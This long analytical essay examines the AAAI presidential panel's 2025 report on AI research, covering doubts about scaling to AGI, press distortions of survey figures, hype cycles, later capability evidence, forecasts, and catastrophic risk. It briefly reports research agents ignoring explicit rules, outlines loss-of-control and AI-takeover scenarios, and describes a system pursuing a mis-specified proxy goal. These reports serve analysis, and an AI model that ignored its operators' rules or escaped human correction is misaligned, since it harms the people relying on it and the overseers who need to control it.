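Some accounts of the survey give an even higher figure. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (25 March 2025), an article on a technology trade site, says the survey found that 84% of AI professionals consider neural networks alone insufficient for AGI. The article gives neither the question nor a page number. Scientific American describes what must be the same result, but without a percentage. It reports that when the AAAI asked whether neural networks alone would be enough to match or surpass human intelligence, "the vast majority said no".

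The 84% figure does not appear in the chapter on reasoning, where a reader might look for it first. Two outlets describe the result in similar terms, so the questionnaire very probably included such a question. But neither outlet gives the question's wording, the answer options or the number of respondents, so the figure is best treated as one reported by the press.

If that figure is right and the same people answered both questions, at least 8% of them thought that neural networks alone would not be enough, but were not among the 76% who called it unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Some may have chosen a neutral answer. Others may have counted search, tools and other non-neural parts among the "current approaches".

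Respondents who doubted scaling also did not necessarily favour symbolic AI. TechFinitive reports that 73% of those who answered on factuality wanted more research on new neural architectures to make models more accurate. LeCun, whom the press treated as an ally of the 76% because he opposes relying on bigger LLMs, has called neuro-symbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. He and Rossi could both have answered "very unlikely" while disagreeing about nearly everything that should come next.

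### The case for scaling in early 2025

The heads of the leading laboratories were far more confident. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI safety, quotes Altman as writing that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI" and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as thinking it was "probably three to five years away". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said it could come as early as 2026. Fortune pointed out that such predictions help to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware and energy. That is a reason to check the laboratory heads' arguments, but people at the laboratories had also seen unreleased systems that most of the AAAI's respondents had not.

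The oldest of those arguments is historical. In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton wrote that researchers since the 1950s had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into machines, only to be outperformed by general methods that used growing computing power. He told *Nature* in 2025 that the lesson still applied and that adding a more hand-crafted symbolic element was "probably a mistake". Critics reply that the best chess program, Stockfish, pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves. But Stockfish also fits Sutton's argument, because the general methods he recommends are "search and learning", and exploring a tree of moves is search. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how to label the same programs. Sutton's essay also defends methods that improve with computing power, which need not be LLMs.

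A second argument is that scaling had been predictable. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a language model's loss, a score of how badly it predicts the next word, falls as developers use more computing power for training. They found a power law, roughly

loss ∝ (computing power)^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore lowers the loss by about 11%. This pattern held over many orders of magnitude, which is remarkable in machine learning, and it gave companies a reason to expect returns from larger investments. But halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power. The law also covers only word prediction, so it can't be used to work out at what loss, if any, a model becomes able to renovate a house.

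Supporters could reply that new abilities had kept appearing as the loss fell. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for systems of cooperating agents, quotes two strong statements of this view. In 2022 Scott Reed and colleagues at DeepMind wrote that "scaling data, compute and parameters" could produce an agent capable of many tasks. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further, writing that current LLMs such as ChatGPT had already achieved "the most important parts" of AGI. Norvig later contributed to the AAAI's chapter on AGI, so the chapter's contributors were less uniformly sceptical than readers might infer from its most famous percentage. *Position* itself accepts that scaling works but regards the shrinking marginal gains as a bottleneck.

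In early 2025, the case for scaling plus engineering was more plausible than the case for size alone, which few people were making. Developers would keep enlarging the models and deal with each weakness as it came up. Reasoning models would help with planning, document retrieval would make up for poor memory, and programming tools would handle arithmetic and logic. DeepSeek had just matched the performance of much more expensive American models, which Live Science took as a blow to the assumption that scaling could always bring improvements. DeepSeek's result was at least as good an argument for engineering, since cheaper training lets a laboratory do more with the same hardware.

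The sceptics' strongest reply was that such fixes only imitate the missing ability. *Continual Learning* argues that notes in a prompt create an "illusion" of memory. This might be good enough for someone who wants a bookkeeper, as long as the notes fit in the prompt, but probably not for someone who wants a colleague who gets better at the job every year.

Hassabis has named continual learning and world models (internal models of how the world works) among the advances still needed for AGI, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, a forum post about his interviews. Both are close to items on the panel's list. Someone with his views could have told the AAAI that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI and still expected AGI by 2030.

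## What does the report say about hype, and how was its best-known figure reported?

In the chapter on hype, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, Brooks argues that people have repeatedly expected too much of AI, and he asks what researchers can do about it. Within weeks of the report's publication, journalists were using its survey result on scaling to make stronger claims than the survey could support.

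### Seventy years of hype

Brooks writes that AI has gone through several hype cycles since 1956, when a workshop gave the field its name. When expectations collapsed, funding sometimes dried up for all of AI, or for one branch such as robotics or neural networks. Researchers call these periods AI winters. The historian Thomas Haigh, whom Brooks cites, blames the winter of the late 1980s on a burst bubble. A winter is poor evidence that an idea is bad, though, since neural networks went through one and are the basis of the current boom.

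Brooks fits this history to a curve from the business intelligence company Gartner, which divides the public life of a technology into five stages:

1. a technology trigger, when something new attracts attention
2. a peak of inflated expectations
3. a trough of disillusionment
4. a slope of enlightenment, as people learn what the technology is good for
5. a plateau of productivity

In November 2024 Gartner estimated that generative AI had just passed its peak. Brooks told Gizmodo that he included the curve because the same rise and disappointment had occurred "across so many different fields". He took this as a reason to be cautious about whatever is supposedly coming "any second now".

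The curve describes expectations, so it can't show how good a technology is or how fast it is improving. It is also hard to tell where on the curve a technology is. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, an article on the latest AI100 report, says that the chip maker Nvidia drove over 15% of the gains in US stocks in 2025. One might have expected investors to be less enthusiastic by then if the peak had passed by late 2024. But the same article quotes the verdict that AI "is not yet paying its way", which sounds more like the trough.

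Brooks also writes that all hype bubbles burst, because "the essence of hype is that it is beyond reality". This is nearly true by definition. It gives no way to tell in advance which expectations are hype, and it leaves out the possibility that the technology later meets those expectations.

He is more useful on what is new about the current cycle. Hype used to stay mostly in conference papers and science magazines, but now it fills the mainstream press and social media. Generative AI is also perhaps the first kind of AI that most people have knowingly used, so they have little to compare it with when they hear a bold claim.

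The word "AI" makes this worse. Brooks borrows a comparison from *AI Snake Oil*, a 2024 book by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. If "vehicle" were the only word for bicycles, rockets and container ships, almost any claim about what vehicles can do would be false of most of them. Similarly, someone who reads that "AI" can write a good essay may conclude that "AI" will soon drive lorries.

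In Brooks's view, some social scientists made roughly that mistake. They studied how to help truck drivers who would lose their jobs to self-driving trucks, relying on forecasts that turned out to be far too optimistic. Hype can therefore waste the time of researchers in other fields as well as investors' money.

Brooks describes himself and other veterans as trying to remain "honest brokers" while newcomers make claims that don't match reality. He isn't sure expert opinion or peer-reviewed papers have any effect on a debate now driven by social media and the search for clicks. The last of the chapter's research challenges is how professionals can get back into the conversation if it has left them out. Brooks offers no answer of his own, and the nearest thing to one is the survey's list of remedies.

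### What respondents thought of the hype

Of the about 171 people who answered the questions on hype, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches the reality, including 32% who disagreed strongly. The 79% amounts to about 135 people, or 28% of everyone who took the survey.

When asked how the mismatch was hindering research, 74% of respondents said that hype drives research directions, 12% said that theoretical work suffers, and 4% said that fewer students are interested in academic research. These add up to exactly the 90% that Brooks gives as the total, so respondents could probably choose only one answer. If so, many more than 12% may think that theory suffers. Gizmodo slightly misread this result, describing the 74% as a share of the 90%, which would make it only 67% of those who answered.

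Most respondents also supported every remedy on offer:

| Proposed community initiative | Agree | Strongly agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educate the public about the variety of AI techniques | 45% | 42% | 87% |
| Fact-check claims about AI | 51% | 27% | 78% |
| Hold public debates and publish the recordings | 46% | 28% | 74% |
| Rate the maturity of AI technology every year | 42% | 19% | 61% |

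Education was the clear favourite, and the press and venture capitalists were among the people to educate listed in the question. Researchers whose techniques are out of fashion have an obvious interest in educating those groups. It was also easy to agree, since none of the published questions covered who would do the work or pay for it.

Brooks concludes that most respondents felt the perception of AI was "overblown". That may be right, but respondents were asked only whether perception matches reality, and someone who thinks the public *underestimates* AI would also have disagreed. Kautz, who chaired the chapter on factuality, seems to hold that view. He told Gizmodo that most of the public, and even most AI researchers, underestimate the best systems, and that perception "lags about a year or two behind the technology".

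Some outlets removed the ambiguity. Search Engine Journal's *AI Researchers Warn* lists "overly optimistic" public perception as a finding. The Ukrainian site Mezha reported that 79% found public perceptions unrealistic. It also mistakenly named Brooks, rather than Rossi, as the panel's leader.

### What the press did with the 76%

In the survey, 76% of respondents doubted that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Reporters changed this finding in several ways, some more serious than others.

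The most common change was to replace "current AI approaches" with language models. Live Science said the question was about scaling up LLMs. The Decoder used "language models" in its headline and "existing AI systems" in its text. The mistake is fairly forgivable because the original claim is broader. Anyone who doubts that any current approach will scale to AGI must also doubt that LLMs will, so at least as many respondents should have expressed doubt if asked about LLMs alone. But the narrower version omits that these respondents also doubted the other approaches already in use. A reader might think they expected another existing technique to succeed if companies spent the money on it instead.

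TechSpot narrowed the other half of the question by describing scaling as "adding more computing power and data to current AI models". That is a reasonable explanation of the term, but some respondents may have had a less crude approach in mind.

A more serious change turned doubt about reaching AGI into a judgement on the industry's spending. Landymore's article for the site Futurism, *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, gives the question almost word for word. It then adds that "it's safe to say that scaling is widely seen as a dead end", and the headline attributes this view to the researchers. But a company can make a great deal of money from a model that falls well short of AGI, and scaling could be a necessary part of a method that eventually gets there.

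The judgment on spending seems to come from Russell, who told *New Scientist* that the vast investments in scaling had always seemed to him "misplaced". Landymore and TechSpot both placed this remark near the survey result. It is one contributor's opinion, and the 76% doesn't support it, because the question wasn't about money.

Live Science went further than Landymore. It said most of the researchers polled believed that technology companies had reached a dead end "and money won't get them out of it". The headline puts "dead end" in quotation marks, but nobody quoted in the article uses the phrase. It also says "scientists agree", though about a quarter of respondents gave neither of the two doubtful answers. According to Live Science, respondents saw a mismatch between perception and reality because of stalled benchmarks and DeepSeek's cheap model, but the published results contain neither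 reason.

In Gizmodo's version, scaling "will not be sufficient", which replaces a judgement of probability with a flat denial. The word "sufficient" does echo the panel's own comment on the result. But according to Gizmodo's headline, experts say the field is on the "wrong path", and an approach can be insufficient and still be on the right path.

In May 2025, *The New York Times* left scaling out of its account of the question. Its article, which Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon* quotes at length, reported that over three-quarters of respondents thought "the methods used to build today's technology" were unlikely to lead to AGI. Someone who thinks today's methods will work once researchers improve them, but that scaling alone won't be enough, would fit the AAAI's 76% but not the newspaper's version. The headline also made the result part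 of an argument about timing. The newspaper argued that AGI needs a new idea, which "could arrive tomorrow", and that the industry would then, by the newspaper's own estimate, need years to develop it.

eWeek's *Billions of Dollars Wasted?* departs furthest from the survey result. Its full headline claims that 76% of AI researchers consider AGI "unrealistic", turning doubt about one way of reaching AGI into doubt about AGI itself. The article is more careful and says that AGI is out of reach "with today's AI models". RTInsights covered the same survey of 475 people under a headline about "cautious optimism" for AGI.

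Among the outlets that set the question in a wider debate, the French news agency AFP kept closest to it. Its story *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), which Fortune carried, quotes the phrase "scaling up current approaches" and keeps the word "unlikely". Barfield generalises the result to most academics, and his other main change is to use it to support LeCun's claim, which is only about LLMs.

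Barfield's article also includes a possible explanation for the result, which the other accounts lack. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, told him that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to go to work for the companies developing them. If so, a survey in which two-thirds of respondents are academics would show more doubt than exists in the whole field, even if every academic had replied. This doesn't settle who is right, because the optimists may have left academia because they understood the technology better or because they were more easily carried away.

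TechSpot and IBM both described the scepticism as "growing". It may have been, but one survey can't show that, and neither article cites an earlier round to compare it with.

Gizmodo's "panel of hundreds" confused the survey's respondents with the panel, an easy mistake because the survey answers appear in the panel's own chapters. Smith avoided it in her announcement by saying that the report draws on the community's feedback as well as the panel's views.

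### Does exaggeration only run one way?

The coverage of the 76% figure is an argument against Brooks's chapter, which treats excessive optimism about AI as the only error worth correcting. The question under the chapter's title is how to challenge "exaggerated claims", and all of its examples, from AI winters to self-driving trucks, are of people expecting too much. The claim that most researchers consider AGI unrealistic is also exaggerated, but it is too pessimistic.

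Robert Wiblin, a podcast host, examined another widely repeated figure, that 95% of companies' AI projects fail. He found that only about 20% of the companies had piloted a custom AI tool, and that about a quarter of those pilots succeeded. A quarter of 20% is 5%, so the 95% figure counted every company that never tried as a failure. Wiblin blames both the media and the report behind the figure, which misdescribed its own graph. *Beyond the AI hype*, a guide from the think tank CFG, describes claims about AI as ranging from "revolutionary breakthrough to overhyped disappointment".

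Still, Brooks has a reasonable case. Companies that need to raise billions have a strong incentive to overpromise, and nobody gains nearly as much from making AI sound worse than it is. The field's record since 1956 is also a good reason to discount bold forecasts. Brooks does acknowledge that AI has made progress. His first takeaway sets the hype "against a background of constant delivery of new and important technologies", and the last stage of Gartner's curve is a productive one. A public repository of predictions, another remedy in the survey, would reveal forecasts that were too cautious as well as too bold.

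Brooks's case is weakened because he considers only the harm of expecting too much. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Barfield that AGI deserves serious attention even if the heads of the laboratories are too optimistic about when it will arrive, just as people would plan for a real chance of another giant pandemic. A government that learned from Brooks's chapter to discount every large claim might not plan for AGI. The charge of one-sidedness is therefore mostly fair, although it applies more to the chapter's framing than to its remedies, several of which would also correct expectations that are too low.

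Brooks had a chance to discuss this publicly with Dietterich, Stone and Marcus in a video discussion that Rossi moderated. AIhub published the video on 2 January 2026, but *AAAI presidential panel* (Smith, 2026) lists the speakers without summarising what they said. The discussion probably took place six months earlier, because *AAAI webinar* (UMBC, 2025), a university notice, lists a session on the same subject with the same five people for 19 June 2025, and both pages describe it as the second in the series. The advertised topics were the history of hype cycles, the public's first encounter with AI through generative models, and practical ways to assess claims about what AI can do.

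Brooks's and Dietterich's comments to reporters in 2025 show more clearly how their views differ. Brooks focused on the public debate, which he thought was "too accepting of the hype level as accurate". Dietterich talked to Live Science about business, saying that big technological advances had usually taken 10 to 20 years to show big returns and that he wouldn't be surprised if many generative AI startups failed. But he also thought some would likely be "wildly successful", which is hard to reconcile with the phrase "dead end" in the article's headline.

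## Has the doubt about scaling held up since March 2025?

AI has improved faster since March 2025 than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of actual progress. He found that AI experts and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) had underestimated progress, while the heads of AI companies had overestimated it only slightly. Nobody has yet built a system that everyone would accept as AGI, so the 76% of survey respondents who doubted that scaling would produce it may still be right. How strongly the recent progress counts against them depends on what they took "current AI approaches" to mean.

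### Factual questions

Kautz noted that in December 2024 the best models answered fewer than half the SimpleQA questions correctly. Around 60% of respondents doubted that anyone would soon solve either factuality or trustworthiness.

The top score on SimpleQA passed 50% before the report came out. OpenAI announced GPT-4.5 in February 2025 with a score of 62.5%. In November 2025, Google reported 72% for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version of the test. In the same comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored only about 35% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 29%. Later models have probably done better, but progress on this test has clearly been less even than in mathematics or programming.

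These models answered from memory. Perplexity, a search company, reported in February 2025 that a product that searches the web scored 94% on the original test. People can therefore expect far better answers to short factual questions when a model can search than from memory alone. SimpleQA doesn't test long answers, in which errors are harder to spot.

It is difficult to say whether the 60% were right, partly because "soon" doesn't specify a date. The AAAI chapter also reports that 59% of respondents agreed that trustworthiness as currently formulated is ill-defined, and without a definition, nobody can say when researchers have solved it.

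### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in the same month as the AAAI report. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and defined a model's time horizon as how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The best models then had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

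Growth from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months means a doubling every 4.2 months, a little slower than METR's figure. The new tasks differ from the old ones, so the one-hour and 27-hour figures aren't exactly comparable.

Statisticians have found weaknesses in the measure, but none that would make the growth disappear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. A horizon could therefore jump from 3 minutes to 30 without much real improvement. But the growth since March 2025 began above that range, so this weakness doesn't explain the growth.

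The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

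A success rate of 50% is also too low for most unsupervised work. If a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate as it works, the length of task it can complete with probability p is

27 hours × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

| Chance of success | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |

The assumption is crude, since models can notice and fix some mistakes, but it shows how a model with a horizon of more than a day could still be unreliable on a half-hour job.

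Ordinary work may be even harder for AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons that people extrapolate from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This criticism applies to the extrapolations more than to METR's direct measurements, but it is a good reason not to assume that a company can hand over to AI any job that takes a person 27 hours.

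### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude, the company's model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given point can differ from a standard estimate, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains.

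The proof consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves matches the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

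No human has read the claimed proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that, according to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many pages would take 34 years at 20 pages a day.

Alpöge contributed a great deal himself. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, he started in an easier area of mathematics, then moved the search to another that might let him combine two ideas. He says a crucial suggestion near the end came from Claude. Torres cites *Quanta Magazine*, which contrasted these months of expert guidance with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is more famous, but OpenAI's results are better evidence of what a model can do with little help.

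### Three readings of "current AI approaches"

On the narrowest reading, the survey asked respondents only about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4.5 was close to a test of pretraining alone, because OpenAI presented it as its largest model so far and as an advance in pretraining, not in reasoning. It answered 62.5% of the factual questions in SimpleQA correctly, against 15% for o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had trained to reason. On difficult problems from a school mathematics competition, o3-mini got 87% and GPT-4.5 got 37%. So more pretraining had added knowledge, but training in reasoning had improved mathematical skill far more than pretraining had.

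Developers have since combined pretraining with other methods, so nobody has run a clean test of pretraining alone. The results slightly favour those who doubted that scaling pretraining would be enough by itself, because the biggest gains came when it was combined with other methods. But few people at the laboratories were still claiming it would be enough by the time the report appeared.

A broader reading includes neural networks that learn by reinforcement, reason at length and use tools. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. These methods all existed in early 2025, and results since then are evidence against the doubt on this reading. Anyone who expected the methods to stall at hour-long tasks, or to produce no important mathematics, was wrong.

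That still doesn't refute a doubt about AGI. Suppose a respondent gave these methods a 20% chance of reaching AGI, and the progress since then is three times as likely if the methods will reach AGI as if they won't. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to 43% (0.6 divided by 1.4), so the respondent could still tick "unlikely" after changing their mind a lot.

The broadest reading of "current AI approaches" covers everything in use in 2025, including symbolic tools such as Lean. The more methods the phrase includes, the bolder it was to doubt that any of them would scale to AGI, and the more of the later progress counts against that doubt. The main defence of the doubt is that some of the progress may have come from new ideas instead of scale. Laboratories keep many of their methods secret, so outsiders can't measure how much did. But Todd's account suggests a lot of continuity in the methods.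 In March 2025 he named four sources of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, and the software that lets a model work as an agent. He finds that all four have kept working.

### Do proof checkers vindicate symbolic AI?

Lean's checker is clearly symbolic AI, so people who wanted more symbolic AI can point to the Riemann proof as a success. Kambhampati, who co-chaired the chapter on reasoning, had argued in 2024 that LLMs can't plan on their own but can help if external checkers test their proposals. Alpöge and Claude worked in much this way. The chairs also complained that researchers may not realise how far formal methods already exceed human reasoning. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one checker processed the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

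The usual reply is that the network did the creative part and had simply learned to use a tool. Nobody has reported that Anthropic built rules of logic into Claude. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so a neural network was operating the symbolic software.

Models have also become less dependent on such tools. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof worked in Lean to help reach a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold with proofs in ordinary language. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a human, Alessandro Masullo. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

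Advocates of symbolic methods seem to be right about guarantees of correctness. Without Lean, mathematicians would have had very little reason to trust 250,000 pages from a system that sometimes makes things up. The evidence is much weaker for Rossi's further claim that AI needs an explicit structure for reasoning.

In the survey, 61.8% of respondents thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning must be symbolic. That view is as hard to assess as it was then, because the Riemann result is entirely symbolic if judged by the language of the finished proof but hardly symbolic at all if judged by where the ideas came from.

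### The missing abilities

The panel listed long-term planning among the weaknesses of early 2025 systems. Measured by time horizons, AI systems have since improved greatly on tasks with a clear goal, but they have done less well on open-ended projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for computing hardware, and web access. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

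The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. Both agents planned the six-day project poorly. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished with hours to spare and more than half the model budget unspent, even though the papers didn't meet their own standard for success.

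The study is small, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Anthropic has also released stronger models since. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, they saw nearly all the same failures, so a single bad setup probably doesn't explain them.

The same experiment bears on continual learning. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. Many of the written criticisms matched what the human reviewers later wrote, so the agents didn't lack information. But they mostly responded by adding caveats to the findings they already had, whereas a good doctoral student would probably have started again after the third rejection.

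*A Definition of AGI*, the October 2025 paper that Bengio co-wrote, scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at zero for storing new long-term memories, although the model did well on general knowledge and mathematics. Agents now use files and notes instead. Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents still ignored explicit rules, including strict limits on paper length. The result doesn't show whether this was a failure of memory or of judgement about which instructions matter. One suggestion from respondents in the AAAI chapter on factuality was to let agents update their knowledge while staying reliable, which is still a fair description of the problem.

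The mathematical results are least relevant to physical action. Proving theorems and writing software both take place inside a computer, so success at them is weak evidence about whether a robot could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Brooks restated his doubts about robots in a September 2025 essay, arguing that today's humanoids won't learn dexterity from video because video leaves out touch. Self-driving cars have done better than his chapter on hype might suggest. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe them as safer than human drivers. But driving is a single task with a huge amount of data, so this success doesn't settle whether the same methods would work for housework.

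### Checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor and colleagues probably now make the best case for the doubters. They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see "a growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

Reinforcement learning plausibly helps more with programming and mathematics than with choosing a research direction, because it needs a signal of success. A computer can easily provide one by running a program or checking a proof, but the result of a research direction may take years to judge. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that models attempt without external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for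 comparison.

METR's own tests support this. Its researchers asked models to design new evaluations and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an older experiment in which reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, but the advantage disappeared once experts had carried out the ideas.

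All this is good evidence of a gap, but weaker evidence that the gap is growing. Showing growth would require running the same open-ended tests on several generations of models. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so the gap could widen even as models improve on both kinds of task, or it could close later. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly, which should help show whether the gap is growing.

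If the gap persists, scaling could produce systems that are better at mathematics than any mathematician but still can't run a research group. The 76% of respondents who doubted that scaling would lead to AGI would then have been right, even though they didn't foresee much of what scaling could do.

### The 2026 forecasts

Some forecasters think the gap will close very soon. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superhuman. In November 2026, its members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By their definition, AI reaches this level when a company would rather do its research with only its AI systems than with the best human team in the world and no AI. They also give a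 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would be close to AGI, at least for office work.

This was a sudden change. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely moved.

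The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-times speed-up from AI, which matches 2^0.8. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

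The estimate is very uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be between about 1.2 and 2.4 times, and the low end would hardly justify a large change in the forecast. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues used several methods, with results from February 2027 to mid-2028, but some of the methods rely on METR's estimate and others on Anthropic's own reports, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

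Even if the forecast comes true, it might not settle the survey question. Scaling up current methods could produce an AI system that can do research, and that system could invent a fundamentally new method that leads to AGI. Someone who answered "unlikely" because AGI needs a new idea would have been right that it needed one, but wrong that scaling wouldn't lead to AGI.

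## How does the report treat catastrophic risk?

The AAAI report discusses whether people could keep control of very capable AI mainly in Conitzer and Russell's chapter on ethics and safety. They set out an argument that people would probably lose control, but they give it little space and leave it out of their main takeaways. The chapter on AGI also reports answers to three survey questions, on risk, ownership and a halt to research. These answers depend heavily on how the questions were worded.

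Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm to a whole society or to humanity, up to extinction. AI could contribute to a catastrophe while under human control, for example if a terrorist used it to design a weapon. Loss of control is a different danger, in which AI systems act against people's interests and nobody can correct or stop them.

### Are ethics and safety separate subjects?

Conitzer and Russell begin by distinguishing safety from ethics, the two terms in their title. Keeping a self-driving car from running over pedestrians is a safety issue, and keeping a risk-assessment algorithm from discriminating is an ethical one. But the categories overlap. Discrimination in predictive policing can put people in danger, and a recommendation system that gradually draws its users into conspiracy theories is both a safety and an ethical problem. Both require that AI benefit people, although philosophers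 disagree about what that means.

The chairs call it misleading to divide the subject by time, as many people do, with "ethics" covering present harms such as discrimination and "safety" covering future ones such as extinction. They point out that AI can already be unsafe, and that it would be morally wrong to build AI with "a significant chance of wiping out humanity".

Both points are correct, but they mainly show that the labels are bad. A researcher who studies unfair lending and one who studies extinction risk may compete for the same grants and the same minister's attention, whatever they call their work.

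A better reason to treat the problems together is that some have the same cause. Suppose a company wants to please its users, so it trains a recommendation system to maximise the time they spend watching. If conspiracy theories keep people watching, the system will recommend them, though nobody at the company wanted that. The company gave the system a goal that was easy to measure instead of the one it cared about. The argument about extinction depends on developers making the same kind of mistake, so research on avoiding this mistake could help with both problems. The chairs don't spell out this connection, but they do ask how many of the problems a single method could solve. It probably couldn't solve all of them, since no alignment method can determine who should pay when an AI system injures someone.

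The two camps have also worked together to oppose lethal autonomous weapons. The chairs' most recent example of cooperation is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in February 2025 with 700 people attending in person and many more online. Its mission is to ensure that AI systems "are guaranteed to operate safely and ethically", a much higher standard than any laboratory claims to meet. The chairs don't mention that Russell was the association's president. The association held a second conference in 2026.

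### Why the field avoided the subject

The chairs trace the split to the field's history. AI researchers had promised too much, several periods of reduced funding had followed, and other computer scientists viewed the field with suspicion. Before the rise of deep learning, even many machine learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" and stressed how statistical their work was. Researchers learned not to speculate about the future, so philosophers such as Nick Bostrom did so instead. When AI spread, the people worried about its long-term effects and the people worried about its present harms formed separate communities. The second group received "a bit more support" from academics and started conferences on fairness and on AI's effects on society.

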